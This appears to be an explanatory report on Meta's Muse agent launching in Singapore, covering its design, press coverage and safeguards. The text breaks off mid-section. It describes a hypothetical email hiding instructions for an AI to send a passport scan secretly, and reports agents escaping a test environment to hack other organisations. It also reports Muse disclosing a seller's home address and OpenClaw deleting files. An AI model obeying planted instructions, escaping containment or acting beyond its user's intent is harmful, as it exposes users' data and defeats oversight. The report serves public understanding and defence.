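# Privacy and safety concerns over the launch of Meta's Muse agent in Singapore

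## What Muse is and how it reached Singapore

Muse is a personal AI agent from Meta, the company behind Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. It reads a user's email, calendar and other online accounts, and can send messages, book tables and flights, and buy things for them. Meta released it in the United States on 8 September 2026 and in Singapore, its fourth market, on 28 October.

Muse is appealing because users can type or speak an errand as they would to a human assistant, and Muse does it. The unease about Muse begins with its need for access to the accounts that the errand involves. Siew (2026) wrote in *Meta Muse AI agent goes live in Singapore as concerns deepen*, on the technology site Techgoondu, that asking an AI a question takes much less trust than handing over one's email, airline account and shopping details.

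### How an agent differs from a chatbot

A chatbot answers messages using a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to produce more. If a user asks for a restaurant that can seat ten, the chatbot suggests some, but the user still has to make the booking. The chatbot then does nothing until the next message arrives.

An agent runs the same kind of model in a loop and gives it tools. A tool is any function that the surrounding software can carry out when the model calls for it, such as opening a web page, searching an inbox or filling in a form. On each pass, the model receives the user's goal and a record of everything that has happened so far, then writes the next step. The software performs that step, adds the result to the record and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a final report, needs something from the user, or reaches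 a limit on how much it may do. The model itself only produces text, and it becomes an agent because the software turns some of that text into actions.

This loop can run for a long time because it doesn't have to wait for the user's next message. According to Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse continues longer tasks while the app is closed and contacts the user if there is news or a decision to approve. It can do this because the loop runs on a virtual machine (VM) rather than on the phone. A VM is a computer that exists only in software and stays separate from others on the same hardware. Each user gets their own, which Meta calls Muse Secure VM, and it holds the user's data and stored logins alongside the agent. The VM also has its own web browser, which users can watch as Muse works. They can stop Muse and take over the browser at any time, according to Koh's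 *Meta rolls out consumer AI agent in Singapore* (2026) in The Straits Times.

Muse looks like an ordinary text thread. Users can name their agent, give it an avatar and adjust how it talks to them, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Muse also remembers things between conversations and makes unprompted suggestions. In Meta's example, Muse can turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list, then create a dinner party menu that accounts for the guests' diets.

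### One dinner booking, step by step

Meta's suggested uses of Muse for Singaporeans include booking the Chinese New Year reunion dinner, according to *Try Meta's Muse AI Agent Free at New Bahru* (2026), an article on the local lifestyle site DANAMIC. Suppose a user has linked Gmail and Google Calendar to Muse and writes, "Find us a table for ten for reunion dinner, not too far from my parents." The details below are invented, but Muse would handle the request roughly like this.

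1. The model receives the request, along with what Muse has remembered about the user, and its first step is to look at the calendar.
2. The software fetches the calendar entries. The user is free from six o'clock.
3. The model calls for a search of the inbox, in case the family has already discussed the dinner. One email mentions an aunt who has stopped eating seafood.
4. The model turns to the browser and looks for restaurants in the right area. It needs no special link to any of them: Koh noted that Muse can find dining slots and reserve tables on the open web.
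5. The first restaurant is full. That result goes into the record, and on the next pass the model tries another.
6. The second has a table at 7.30pm but wants a deposit. Paying one is a purchase, so Muse stops and asks the user.
7. The user agrees. The software submits the form, the model reads the confirmation page, and Muse puts the dinner in the calendar and reports back.

An agent differs from older kinds of automation at step 5. A fixed script would have failed when the restaurant was full unless a programmer had planned for that case, whereas the model uses the result to choose something else to try. If every restaurant had been full, Muse could have checked again the next morning with the app closed.

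The user in this example wrote one sentence and pressed one button. The software decided everything else without asking, including which emails to open, how far was too far, and which restaurant to try second. How much it decides alone depends on which actions it must check with the user first. Meta gives sending an email and making a purchase as examples of such actions. It is less clear whether a free restaurant reservation also needs a check, although *Meta Just Launched Muse, a Personal AI Agent* (iPhone in Canada, 2026) paraphrases the App Store listing as promising that Muse books dinners "always with your approval".

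### Some terms

A connector links an outside account, such as Gmail or Shopee, to Muse. In the dinner example, Muse accessed the calendar and inbox through connectors and the restaurants' websites through the browser.

A permission is a setting that controls what the agent may see or do, and it stays in place until the user changes it. Meta lets people decide, for instance, whether Muse can only read their mail or can also send it. Koh explained that with read-only permission, Muse cannot send messages, modify files or make a purchase. With read-only access to the calendar, Muse could have found the free evening but could not have added the dinner to it. An approval request is a prompt for the user to allow or refuse a single action before it happens.

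A one-time password (OTP) is a short code that a bank or website sends, by message or email, to confirm a single login or payment. If the restaurant's booking site had texted a code to the user's phone, the run would have paused until the user supplied it. But an agent with access to the user's inbox may be able to read a code sent by email.

Hallucination is the usual term for false information that a language model presents as fact. For example, an agent might report a free restaurant table at 7.30pm that no web page showed. Repeating a web page that is wrong or out of date is a different error, though it leaves the user equally misinformed. A chatbot's false statement appears on a screen, but an agent also adds it to its record and builds on it in later steps.

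A prompt injection is an instruction that someone hides in a web page, email or file and that an agent may mistake for one from its user. The agent's loop creates this weakness because it adds the user's request and the text of a restaurant's page to the same text record, and the model has to work out which carries authority. For example, a page could contain a line, invisible to human visitors, telling any AI that reads it to forward the user's latest emails to a certain address.

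### From the United States to Singapore

Meta named only the United States in its announcement of 8 September. Muse reached Canada on Friday 18 September, not on 8 September as Koh reported in The Straits Times. On the day of the US launch, the news site iPhone in Canada found that the Canadian App Store did not list Muse. Three days later Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, was still promising that it would arrive "very soon", as Vegvari (2026) reported in *Meta Says Its New Muse AI Agent Is Coming to Canada*. Meta announced the Canadian launch on the afternoon of 18 September in a post on X, "Made it to Canada. Where to next?", which Blake (2026) quoted in *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Now Available in Canada*.

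Muse launched next in Japan, on 23 October, its first market outside North America according to Japan Today's *Meta launches personal AI agent Muse in Japan*. Singapore followed five days later and was the agent's first market in Southeast Asia (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta’s Muse AI agents are now available to users in Singapore*). Muse reached Britain on 24 November (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta expands Muse to the U.K*). British users got it on iPhones, Android phones, the web and WhatsApp, with support for local retailers and travel services (Levytam, 2026, *Meta Brings Its Muse AI Agent to the UK*).

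Meta has marketed Muse in Singapore as "the world's first personal AI agent built for everyone", which DANAMIC labelled as Meta's own claim. The claim has some basis. Koh contrasted Muse with OpenAI's Dots and with OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent from November 2025, both of which have been geared more towards office work and software development. But Muse already had competition by September. Blake described it as essentially Meta's version of Grok Bot, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI.

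### What Singapore users get

People in Singapore can download Muse from Apple's App Store or Google Play, or use it on the web. It is free up to a weekly limit, which Meta considers enough for most of what people need. Some limit makes sense because the agent runs its model again at every step, and one errand can take dozens of steps.

Users who want more can pay for a subscription. Koh reported prices of between $22 and $139 but didn't specify the currency or billing period. They are most likely in Singapore dollars per month. The Straits Times normally writes "US$" for American dollars, and if these prices were in US dollars, the most expensive plan would cost 39 per cent more in Singapore than in the United States, where Axios reported the two prices as $20 and $100 a month. Monthly billing also fits the Power and Max plans that Free Press Journal's *Meta Muse India Pricing Tipped* described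 for India, although Meta had not confirmed prices there.

Meta has signed up eight companies for the Singapore version:

- Shopee and Lazada, which are online marketplaces
- Grab, the ride-hailing and payment app
- ShopBack, which Koh described as a payment app
- Singapore Airlines
- Agoda, Klook and Trip.com, which sell travel

With these connected, Muse is meant to compare prices across shops, order the groceries for a particular meal, or plan a trip around the user's tastes and dates. Not all of this worked on the first day. Koh wrote that users would be able to connect the eight apps progressively, and CNA's *Meta launches Muse AI agent in Singapore* (2026) likewise said that connector features would roll out after the launch. On 30 October, two days after the launch, Agoda announced that it was the first travel platform in the region with an active Muse connector, which implies that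 Klook and Trip.com were not yet live. The connector links Muse to Agoda's own AI travel assistant, so Muse users can look for destinations, book hotels and manage itineraries directly with Agoda.

Three weeks after the launch, DANAMIC listed Gmail, Google Calendar and Instagram as accounts that Singapore users could connect, and advised readers to treat the wider set of brands as a plan with no fixed timetable. The article was prompted by a free event on 21 and 22 November at New Bahru, a lifestyle and dining complex, where Meta invited people to try Muse. In the seasonal examples given, Muse could turn travel posts saved on Instagram into a year-end itinerary, or watch the price of a gift until the 12 December online sales.

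### Why Muse matters to Meta

Meta earns its money mainly from advertising, and The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* called the company the world's largest behavioural advertising business. But Muse carries no advertisements, and Meta says it does not share users' conversations or the data in their VMs with its ad systems. Wang told Axios that subscriptions from heavy users help cover the computing costs, and that the company was exploring commerce as another source of revenue.

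Commerce looks like the more important of the two, judging by how people use Muse. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on the company's third-quarter earnings call that shopping was the most common use. More than a quarter of users had asked for help finding deals or making purchases, and the average purchase was more than $200. Hutchinson, who reported these figures in his article on the Singapore launch, thought they might explain the choice of country. Southeast Asia is a key growth area for Meta, and consumers there readily shop inside social media apps. Siew offered another reason, that Singapore has been among the world's strongest adopters of AI.

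Meta also has long-term ambitions for Muse, which it says it designed for billions of people. It calls Muse a first step towards "personal superintelligence", its name for very capable AI that works for one individual. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) appeared the week before the Singapore launch, by which time more than 10 million people in North America had set up accounts. Siew expected Meta to hope that Muse would become part of daily life, as Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram have. If it does, Meta will act as an intermediary between its users and shops, airlines and restaurants when those users decide what to buy.

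## What Singapore news outlets reported at the launch

Singapore's news outlets broadly agreed on Muse's purpose but differed in how much space they gave to its risks. On launch day, CNA and the Chinese-language daily Lianhe Zaobao focused on the services Muse would connect to. The Straits Times tried the agent and reported the results alongside safety problems overseas. A day later, Techgoondu put the concerns in its headline.

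The concerns in this coverage were about access to private data, mistaken or unauthorised actions, money, and trust. The Straits Times' trial gave first-hand evidence mainly about mistakes. Most of the other evidence came from events abroad, and some of the concerns were about AI agents in general.

### Reports that led with convenience

CNA's headline for its launch report focused on how Muse could help with shopping, travel plans and email. Lianhe Zaobao's *Meta旗下个人AI代理Muse登陆新加坡 接入购物餐饮及旅游服务* (2026) ("Meta's personal AI agent Muse arrives in Singapore, linking to shopping, dining and travel services") gave more detail on what the partner companies would add. Users could plan grocery orders through GrabMart and meals out through Grab Dine Out, and collect cashback and restaurant deals through ShopBack. Meta also intends to bring Muse to AI glasses.

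Lianhe Zaobao covered security in one short paragraph that relied entirely on Meta. It quoted no outside experts and did not mention any errands that had gone wrong. This is normal for a launch-day business story, but someone who read only that story would not have known that Muse had already caused trouble in North America.

CNA's later coverage was more cautious. Government agencies issued an advisory on personal agents on 6 November. CNA's *Singapore authorities warn of privacy, security risks from personal AI agents* (2026), Lee's *Singapore authorities urge strict limits on AI agent autonomy* (2026) and AsiaOne's *Thinking of using a personal AI agent?* (2026) covered it. Three weeks later, in Ng's CNA video *Managing the risks of letting a personal AI agent into your life* (2026), cybersecurity experts warned of prompt injection, data leaks and unintended actions. By 3 December, CNA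 was asking its audience in *What’s an AI agent and should you let it pay your bills?* (2026) about letting an agent pay bills, a much bigger step than letting software compare prices.

### Techgoondu's concerns

Siew saw the launch as part of a wider spread of such agents from companies, developers and enthusiasts to ordinary consumers. He said Muse can follow up with its user at a useful moment, for example to ask them to confirm a booking when ticket prices have fallen.

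His first concern was how Muse finds the information it needs. He wrote that, when given a task, it will "burrow through a user's data, from his e-mail to his apps". An agent has to do some of this because people leave most of the details out of a request. Someone who asks Muse to change a flight may not include the booking reference, so the agent has to search the inbox for it and may open several unrelated emails on the way. Muse can only search linked accounts, but a person who links an inbox to change one flight also gives it access to years of other correspondence.

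Siew also wrote that Muse can have trouble with incomplete information and has sometimes misrepresented its user. If Muse guesses a missing detail instead of asking for it, other people may take the guess as the user's own word. As support, Siew cited a Guardian report on a sale in Toronto in which Muse gave a buyer the seller's home address. According to *悬在Muse头上的剑* (2026), a column on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, Muse also told the buyer that the seller was at home when he was out. This case shows that Muse can misrepresent someone, but not how often it does.

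Siew's last concern was the gap in trust between a chatbot and an agent, which is largely a matter of timing. A person can check a chatbot's answer elsewhere before acting on it, but has to place much of their trust in an agent upfront, because they link their accounts before seeing how it will use them. Siew thought Meta would be hoping that Singapore consumers would be willing to do so.

### The Straits Times' trial

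Koh reported that Muse handled several tasks well when The Straits Times tested it. It monitored online weather forecasts and sent reminders to bring an umbrella. It found an overseas trip in her iPhone calendar and pointed out the visa requirements for business travel and the digital arrival card she would need. It also made a restaurant reservation easily.

The travel reminder is the best example of what Muse offers over a chatbot. A chatbot can explain visa rules when asked, but Muse raised them unprompted because it had found the trip in the reporter's calendar. Muse could not have given this warning without reading the calendar, which shows why privacy is hard to separate from usefulness.

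Muse failed to cancel the restaurant booking it had made. It tried to log in to an account on Chope, a booking platform, but the account did not exist. Koh didn't explain why Muse tried to log in. Muse may have booked as a guest, with only a name and contact details, and then tried to cancel as if the booking belonged to an account. Many booking sites send guests a cancellation link by email or text message, and a person would probably have looked for that.

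The failure was small, but it matters for how people can safely use an agent, because a natural way to deal with an agent's mistake is to undo it. If Muse is better at booking than at cancelling, a user who leaves it to handle a reversible task alone may still have to phone the restaurant. A failed cancellation can also cost money where a restaurant charges for no-shows, although Koh reported no charge in this case.

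Muse also recommended a restaurant that had recently closed, because Google's information about it was out of date. A person relying on the same listing could easily have made the same mistake. But people browsing for a restaurant might notice that the latest reviews were old or that one mentioned the closure, and they have less chance to spot these clues when Muse picks the restaurant for them.

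Koh concluded that Muse is not always perfect and sometimes needs hand-holding. Her results support this, but they come from a handful of everyday tasks, too few to give an error rate. She didn't describe Muse buying anything or sending an email, and she didn't report any attempt to trick it with a malicious web page. She also didn't mention whether Muse asked for approval before reserving the table, which would have helped show how much it does on its own.

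### Private data

In the trial, Muse read and used personal data, but Koh reported no leak. She noted that after the US launch, cybersecurity experts had urged people to be careful about giving agents full access to their personal details, because an agent might act unexpectedly. The evidence of actual harm came from the Toronto case, which involved a disclosure.

Meta replied that Muse uses a separate cloud computer, that users choose which accounts it can access, and that it cannot see passwords or payment methods. In the statement Koh quoted, Meta said that credentials, including passwords people type into Muse's browser themselves, go into secure storage "so Muse can use them without seeing them".

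If the storage works as Meta describes, it should make it harder for Muse to reveal a password. It does much less to protect the contents of an inbox, which Muse has to read to be useful. Hiding credentials from Muse doesn't hide a home address, a payslip or a letter from a clinic. Read-only permission doesn't help much here, because Muse can still read them. The most effective protection on Meta's list is the user's choice of which accounts to link, but it works best for people who link very little, and they also get the least use out of Muse.

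### Mistaken and unauthorised actions

The Straits Times' own testing directly supports the worry about mistakes, but not the worry about unauthorised actions. In the two failures Koh described, Muse tried to carry out a cancellation and couldn't, and it gave a bad recommendation. It didn't do anything the reporter had forbidden in either case.

A mistake and a loss of control call for different remedies. In *They can book trips and manage work projects*, published two weeks before the launch as part of a Straits Times series on autonomous agents, Chesterman (2026) argued that the law can deal with many of the mistakes agents make, but that harder questions arise when delegation turns into loss of control. A failed restaurant cancellation is a mistake rather than a loss of control.

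Both he and Koh cited events outside Singapore as examples of loss of control. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an online repository of AI software. Anthropic, Meta and Google soon disclosed that their own systems had hacked other organisations. These disclosures are good evidence that developers can lose control of capable agents, but only indirect evidence about Muse, which Koh did not link to any of the attacks.

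Meta replied mainly by pointing to Muse's requests for approval before it makes a purchase or sends an email. These should prevent some serious mistakes, as long as Muse recognises when it needs to ask and the user reads the request properly. They would not have prevented either failure in the trial. The user wanted the booking cancelled and would have approved the request, and recommending a restaurant doesn't require approval.

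Meta also warns people when they register that Muse may make mistakes, and tells them to review its work. This is sensible advice, but it makes Muse somewhat less convenient. A single check, such as whether a restaurant is still open, takes a minute, but reviewing every booking, reply and calendar entry could take as long as doing some of the errands oneself.

### Money

None of the launch reports described Muse losing a Singapore user's money, and Koh's trial did not include a purchase. The worry about money was therefore mostly general caution, although she also mentioned resistance abroad, where companies including Amazon and JPMorgan Chase block outside agents.

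The Straits Times published Roy Ka-Wei Lee's *Your own personal AI agent. What could possibly go wrong?* (2026) on 12 October, in the same series as Chesterman's article. Lee imagined telling an assistant to find the best deal on Apple's new iPhone Duo and buy it. Even this seemingly clear instruction leaves the agent to decide what "best" means, such as the lowest price, the fastest delivery or a seller with a good warranty. An agent that misunderstands its user could spend money or cancel a booking before the user realises anything is wrong.

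Meta's two assurances about payments address different parts of this problem. Hiding card details from the agent should help prevent theft of the card number. But Muse can still use a card it can't see, so users depend on the approval request to stop it from buying the wrong phone. They will catch a bad choice only if the request shows enough about the product and the seller, and if they read it. Neither the trial nor Meta's statements in the launch coverage showed how well this works for a real purchase.

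### Trust

Trust was the broadest of the four worries and the hardest to test. John Thornhill treated it as a matter of accountability in *‘Know Your Agent’ will be the new rule of the AI age* (2026), which The Straits Times published five days before the Singapore launch. Banks have long had to check who their customers are under "Know Your Customer" rules, which make money laundering harder. Thornhill argued that as software starts to act for customers, every person and business will have to know their agent too. In his view, agents have no motives, but people can program them for good or bad purposes, and they can behave in ways that nobody can explain.

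Employers learn to trust a human assistant partly by getting to know that person's motives and habits. It is difficult to judge an agent this way, and its friendly manner is a poor guide to either. In a caption to Chesterman's article, The Straits Times described Muse and OpenAI's Dots as part of an industry-wide competition to make agents seem "less threatening and more lovable". CNA reported that the Singapore authorities, in their November advisory, told people not to give agents the implicit trust they might give a human assistant.

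Many Singaporeans seem willing to try agents anyway. Lianhe Zaobao linked its launch story to an earlier report that 59 per cent of consumers in Singapore accept AI agents for shopping, a higher share than in Britain or the United States but lower than in China. The figure probably overstates how many people would give Muse access to everything it can use, because accepting help with shopping is a smaller step than letting an agent into one's email. DANAMIC evidently expected some hesitation, since its article on the New Bahru event included the question "Would you let an AI read your inbox?"

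Meta Singapore's managing director, Nicole Tan, did not directly address these doubts in the statements the newspapers quoted. She told The Straits Times that Muse was meant to make everyday life easier. In Lianhe Zaobao, she emphasised that Muse would connect to local and regional brands, so that people could get things done through services they already know and love. Those familiar names may well reassure people, but Singaporeans trust Grab or Singapore Airlines because they have used them for years, and that is little evidence that Muse will order the right groceries or book the right flight.

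## How Meta says Muse protects accounts and data

Meta designed Muse on the assumption that any agent of this kind will make mistakes, and that attackers will sometimes manipulate it through the data it reads, according to *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026). Sheasha, an engineer and vice-president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, wrote that staff there had been using Muse since early 2026, and that giving it access to their own inboxes and calendars "didn't always work out as planned". Meta trained the model to guard against prompt injection and built the surrounding system to limit the damage if that training failed.

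Training alone isn't enough, because a model can't reliably tell its user's instructions from a stranger's. So Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to text that a stranger may have written, and a way to send information out. A stranger can then write instructions that get the agent to send them the private data. Muse has all three once a user links an email account and lets it send messages.

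In October 2025, Meta drew on Willison's idea for its "Agents Rule of Two". Under this rule, an agent may work alone with any two of three abilities similar to Willison's, but an agent with all three needs human supervision or another reliable check. By this rule, Muse shouldn't handle email unsupervised.

### A separate computer for each user

Because each user has a separate Muse Secure VM, one person's agent shouldn't be able to reach another person's files. Sheasha described each VM as "two isolated security domains on one box". Muse works in a container, a sealed-off area that holds the user's working files and the tools Muse runs. The parts that protect the user are outside the container. XenoSpectrum's *MetaのAI「Muse」は一人1台のクラウドPCで動く* (2026) ("Meta's AI 'Muse' runs on one cloud PC per person") listed these as Sentinel, the service that manages credentials, and the database of Muse's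 past work.

Muse can have full administrator rights inside the container without having any outside it. If a hidden instruction caused Muse to try to switch off Sentinel, the attempt should fail because Muse has no access to the controls that turn Sentinel off.

Users see the browser as part of Muse's computer, but XenoSpectrum explained that it runs in a separate virtual environment, which the VM reaches through an intermediary service. This should help keep malicious web pages away from the user's files. The language model also runs outside the VM. Users who inspected their VMs found two virtual processors and about 8GB of memory, roughly what a cheap laptop has and far too little to run a leading model.

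Isolation can contain a break-in, but it can't stop Muse from misusing an account the user has linked. Gmail is on Google's servers, and Muse reaches it with the user's permission. Muse could therefore misunderstand a request to tidy the inbox and delete the wrong emails without breaching its isolation. Axios reported this kind of error with a different agent, OpenClaw, which deleted files after Summer Yue, who works at Meta, gave it access to her email.

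### Using a password without seeing it

When someone links an account such as Gmail to Muse, the service typically issues an access token, a long string of characters that lets Muse into the account. The user can cancel the token without changing the password. On a website with no connector, the user may have to type a password into Muse's browser. Meta puts both tokens and passwords in secure storage, outside the container.

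Muse then works with substitutes, which the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi called surrogate tokens. The general idea is that the model specifies which login to use, and the credential service supplies the real one when the request goes out. The password never enters the model's text record, so Muse can't repeat it in an email, even if a hidden instruction persuades it to try. Payments similarly use a card number that works only once.

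This helps protect against theft. A thief with the real password could log in repeatedly from any computer without going through Sentinel, while someone who hijacks Muse has to work through Muse's machine and its checks. But a hijacked Muse can still misuse a login without seeing it, as it can with a payment card.

Access to an inbox also weakens the protection for other accounts, even ones the user hasn't linked. Many websites let people reset a forgotten password through a link in an email, and an agent that reads the inbox can read that link.

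### Sentinel's check on what leaves the machine

Sentinel is a separate program that controls everything Muse tries to send to the internet or to a linked service. It allows or blocks each action Muse proposes, or prompts the user to decide. According to SiliconANGLE, it compares each action with the policies already in place. For instance, if a user has let Muse read their calendar, Sentinel can allow a request for Thursday's entries without prompting them. If no policy covers an action, Sentinel prompts the user.

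Meta also uses a separate set of models to check the inputs and outputs of the model that runs Muse for signs of prompt injection. These detectors can stop an attack early, but only if they recognise it, and Willison pointed out that an attacker can phrase a malicious instruction in endless ways. Sentinel's task is easier in one respect because it checks the resulting action instead of the text, and there are far fewer ways to send a file out of a machine than to word a request for it.

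Sentinel has more difficulty inferring what the user would want. An email that sends a payslip to an address the user has never written to could be data theft or a rental application. Blocking all such emails would make Muse much less useful, but allowing them all would leave the user's documents exposed. Sentinel can pass difficult cases to the user, who then has to judge them.

Meta has also kept working on the models. In October, *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered the company's account of the safeguards for its newer Muse Wonder models. Better models should be harder to trick, but even a strong model will sometimes make mistakes, which was Sheasha's reason for building the other defences.

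### Permissions and approval requests

Some services offer more specific controls than the read-only setting. Axios reported that users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. For example, a user might let Muse send emails only during the week it is arranging a family trip.

Permissions are the most dependable of these controls because no one has to judge each action correctly as it happens. If Muse has no permission to send email, Sentinel can block every attempt without checking the reason for it. But permission to send email covers harmful messages as well as helpful ones.

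Muse may still have to ask the user before using a permission. Sentinel sends the approval request to the user without passing it through the model. If the model wrote the request, a hidden instruction could make it describe an email to a stranger as a routine confirmation. The model could also report an approval the user never gave if it passed on the answer. Banks protect online card payments in a similar way by showing the shop's name and the amount in their own app, where a dishonest shop can't alter them.

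The direct route makes the request harder to fake, but the user still has to read it. Meta's executives told Axios that making people approve every small action can undermine safety, because they may start approving requests reflexively. Meta therefore designed Muse to ask about more sensitive actions and to go ahead with lower-risk ones that the user has already authorised.

There is good evidence of this problem. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved roughly 93 per cent of permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as they saw more. The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the prompts were probably for harmless steps. The falling attention is more worrying, because it means a dangerous request is most likely to get through after a long run of harmless ones.

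Muse's users may do somewhat better, because most people can judge an email to their landlord more easily than a programmer can judge an unfamiliar command. But they will often answer on a phone while doing something else, and the appeal of Muse is that they don't have to think about the errand. Asking users less often should help them take each request seriously, though it also lets Muse do more without their review.

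### An email with a hidden instruction

Suppose a user in Singapore has linked Gmail to Muse and allowed it to read and send mail. Someone posing as an air-conditioner servicing company emails the user, offering an appointment on Wednesday or Thursday. Below the signature, in white text on a white background, the sender has added instructions for any AI reading the message to find a scan of the user's passport, send it to another address and not mention it. The user doesn't see the hidden text and types, "Reply to the aircon people and take Thursday."

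**What Muse reads.** The Gmail connector fetches the whole message. The white paragraph was invisible on the user's screen, but in Muse's record it is ordinary text beside the user's request. If Meta's detectors find the injection when they examine the record, the attack may end here. The model may also ignore the paragraph because of its training. The rest of the example covers the case where both defences fail.

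The model requests a search of the mailbox for a passport. Sentinel allows it because the user has let Muse read mail, and the search finds a scan from an old visa application. The model then drafts two emails. One would accept the Thursday appointment, and the other would send the scan to the address in the white paragraph.

Sending an email is a sensitive action, so Sentinel holds both messages and asks the user about them. It doesn't need to detect the white paragraph to do this.

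The user sees two approval requests. One is for the reply they wanted, and the other is for an email to a stranger with a scan of their passport attached. If the second request shows the recipient and the attachment, anyone who reads it will refuse, and Muse will send only the reply.

In this version the defences work even though the attacker has fooled the model. A small change would make the attack much harder to stop. The attacker expects a reply, so they could use the white paragraph to instruct Muse to include the passport number in it. Sentinel would then check a single email to the person the user asked Muse to answer. The user would receive one approval request, which they were expecting, and only the wording of the email would show that anything was wrong. A busy person could easily approve it after reading the first line.

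If the user had earlier authorised Muse to send routine replies without asking, it might not have asked for approval. Read-only permission would have stopped Muse from sending either version through Gmail, but the user would have had to reply to the company themselves.

### The activity record

Meta says Muse gives people a complete audit trail of what it has done and what it plans to do. In the passport example, the trail should show a search that the user never asked for. Even if the user had refused to send the scan, that entry would be a useful warning that something in the email had misled Muse.

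The database of past work is outside the container, which should make it difficult for a hijacked agent to hide what it did. The list of planned actions may be more valuable, since it gives the user a chance to stop a bad step before Muse takes it. After Muse sends an email, the user can use the database to work out what the recipient now knows, but not to unsend it.

The record also helps only if someone reads it, and few people will check every step after a successful booking. It is probably most useful when something has gone wrong and the user wants to know how.

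### What outsiders have found

Several outsiders have examined parts of Muse, but there doesn't appear to be a published independent audit of the whole system. XenoSpectrum described one user, Rohan Adwankar, who inspected his own virtual machine and found a container inside it, as Meta had said. His inspection supports Meta's description of the layout, but it covers only one user's account and didn't show how well the layers would withstand an attack.

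Meta also pays people who report flaws. Sheasha announced rewards of up to $300,000, including up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user. Meta probably doesn't consider prompt injection solved, since it is offering so much for an example.

This programme soon produced a serious report. According to Reuters' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* (2026), an outside researcher found a flaw that could have given an attacker access to a user's VM and the emails and files in it. Meta initially rated its severity third-highest on a five-point scale, and was adding a clearer safety warning to Muse. Reuters was relaying The Information's account of an internal document, and Meta didn't immediately comment.

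Meta's engineers had found problems with the isolation before the launch. Koebler (2026) reported in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, on the technology site 404 Media, that at least one flaw could have let an ordinary user break out of their VM and reach sensitive Meta databases. On 27 August, less than two weeks before the launch, security teams began a several-week push to strengthen the system. An anonymous source at Meta called some of the protections "half-baked" and said many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable.

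Three Meta executives confirmed the rush in an internal post, and the rush continued after the public had begun using Muse. Koebler acknowledged that finding and fixing flaws before a launch is normal security work, and one source can't establish what many engineers believe. A Meta spokesperson told 404 Media that the company was proud of its work to make Muse safe, secure and private.

The most direct test came in November. In *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse*, Khandelwal (2026) reported that the security firm NebuSec had defeated the protections on a single user's machine in a laboratory, without reaching other users' machines. The firm says Muse's team has fixed the flaws, but Meta has not publicly confirmed this. The test gives some support to Meta's claim that it keeps users apart, at least against this attack, but counts against the idea that the layers inside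 one machine will reliably contain a hijacked agent. NebuSec said each control had worked as designed, which suggests that the weakness lay in how the controls worked together.

Data can also leak through a feature that is working normally. In October, IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Under Fire After Researchers Uncover 6,800 Share Links* (2026) reported that security researchers had found more than 6,800 Muse share links in public records of the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of site names. The links exposed sensitive data, and Meta paused the sharing feature. Users who share a document by link usually expect only the recipients to find it. Isolating the VM offers little protection once strangers can look up the address of a shared copy.

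### What Meta itself can reach

The Secure VM protects users from one another and, to some extent, from their own agent, but Meta can still access their data. Meta's launch announcement implied this when it promised a later version, Muse Confidential VM, that would encrypt the whole machine with a key held only by the user, "so not even Meta can access it". Until then, users depend on company policy, rather than encryption, to keep Meta's staff out of their emails and files.

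Some data leaves the VM in normal use too. The model runs on other servers, so Muse has to send them whatever text the model needs for the next step. Sheasha wrote that Muse sends only limited data for this purpose and for telemetry (information about how the software is running). But if the next step is to answer an email from a clinic, that data will probably include the email.

A policy can work well for years, but users can't check that everyone at Meta follows it, and it does little against an intruder who gets into Meta's systems. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk at a conference of the computing association USENIX, OpenAI engineer Tetali argued that technical protections can give stronger guarantees than policy alone, and ones that outsiders can audit. If Meta didn't hold the encryption key, a dishonest employee or an intruder who copied the storage would find only scrambled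 data.

Protecting data is harder for an agent than for an encrypted backup. Muse works while the user's phone is off, so software in Meta's data centre must be able to read the user's data without the phone. The usual solution is confidential computing, in which the processor decrypts data only inside a protected area that the machine's owner can't look into. Before the user's app releases the key, it can request remote attestation, a cryptographic proof of which software is running in that area.

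Tetali noted that such systems still leave problems with software updates, incidents and the boundaries of trust. An update could replace the software that a user had good reason to trust. If the model's servers lacked the same protection, Meta could still read any text Muse sent them. Meta's announcement didn't explain how the Confidential VM would deal with this.

Meta said in September that it would introduce the Confidential VM "later this year", and Axios reported that the company was aiming to release it before the end of December. No release was apparent by 5 December 2026, so people in Singapore who had linked their accounts were still relying on the Secure VM and Meta's policy.

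The Confidential VM would make little difference in the passport example. Muse would still have to read the email to answer it, so the white paragraph would still reach the model. Encryption can keep Meta out of the machine, but it can't stop Muse from putting private information into a message it has permission to send.

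## The Toronto sale in which Muse gave out a home address

Muse can put private information into a message even when no attacker has tricked it, as Matt Robb discovered in late September 2026. Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, had let Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Muse accepted a low offer and gave the buyer Robb's home address. While the buyer was waiting outside, Muse told him that Robb was there. Robb learned of the visit only after the buyer had turned up.

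Siew cited this case when Muse launched in Singapore. Meta's security seems to have worked as designed. The trouble came mostly from a permission that allowed much more than Robb realised.

### How the sale went wrong

Robb had seen Muse's avatar, which looks like a plush toy, on Instagram and wanted to know whether the agent could spare him some haggling. He went into it "like a guinea pig", he said in an interview in Sataua's *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Fortune, 2026). He gave Muse his building's address as the pickup location and chose "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), this setting let Muse answer buyers without asking him each time.

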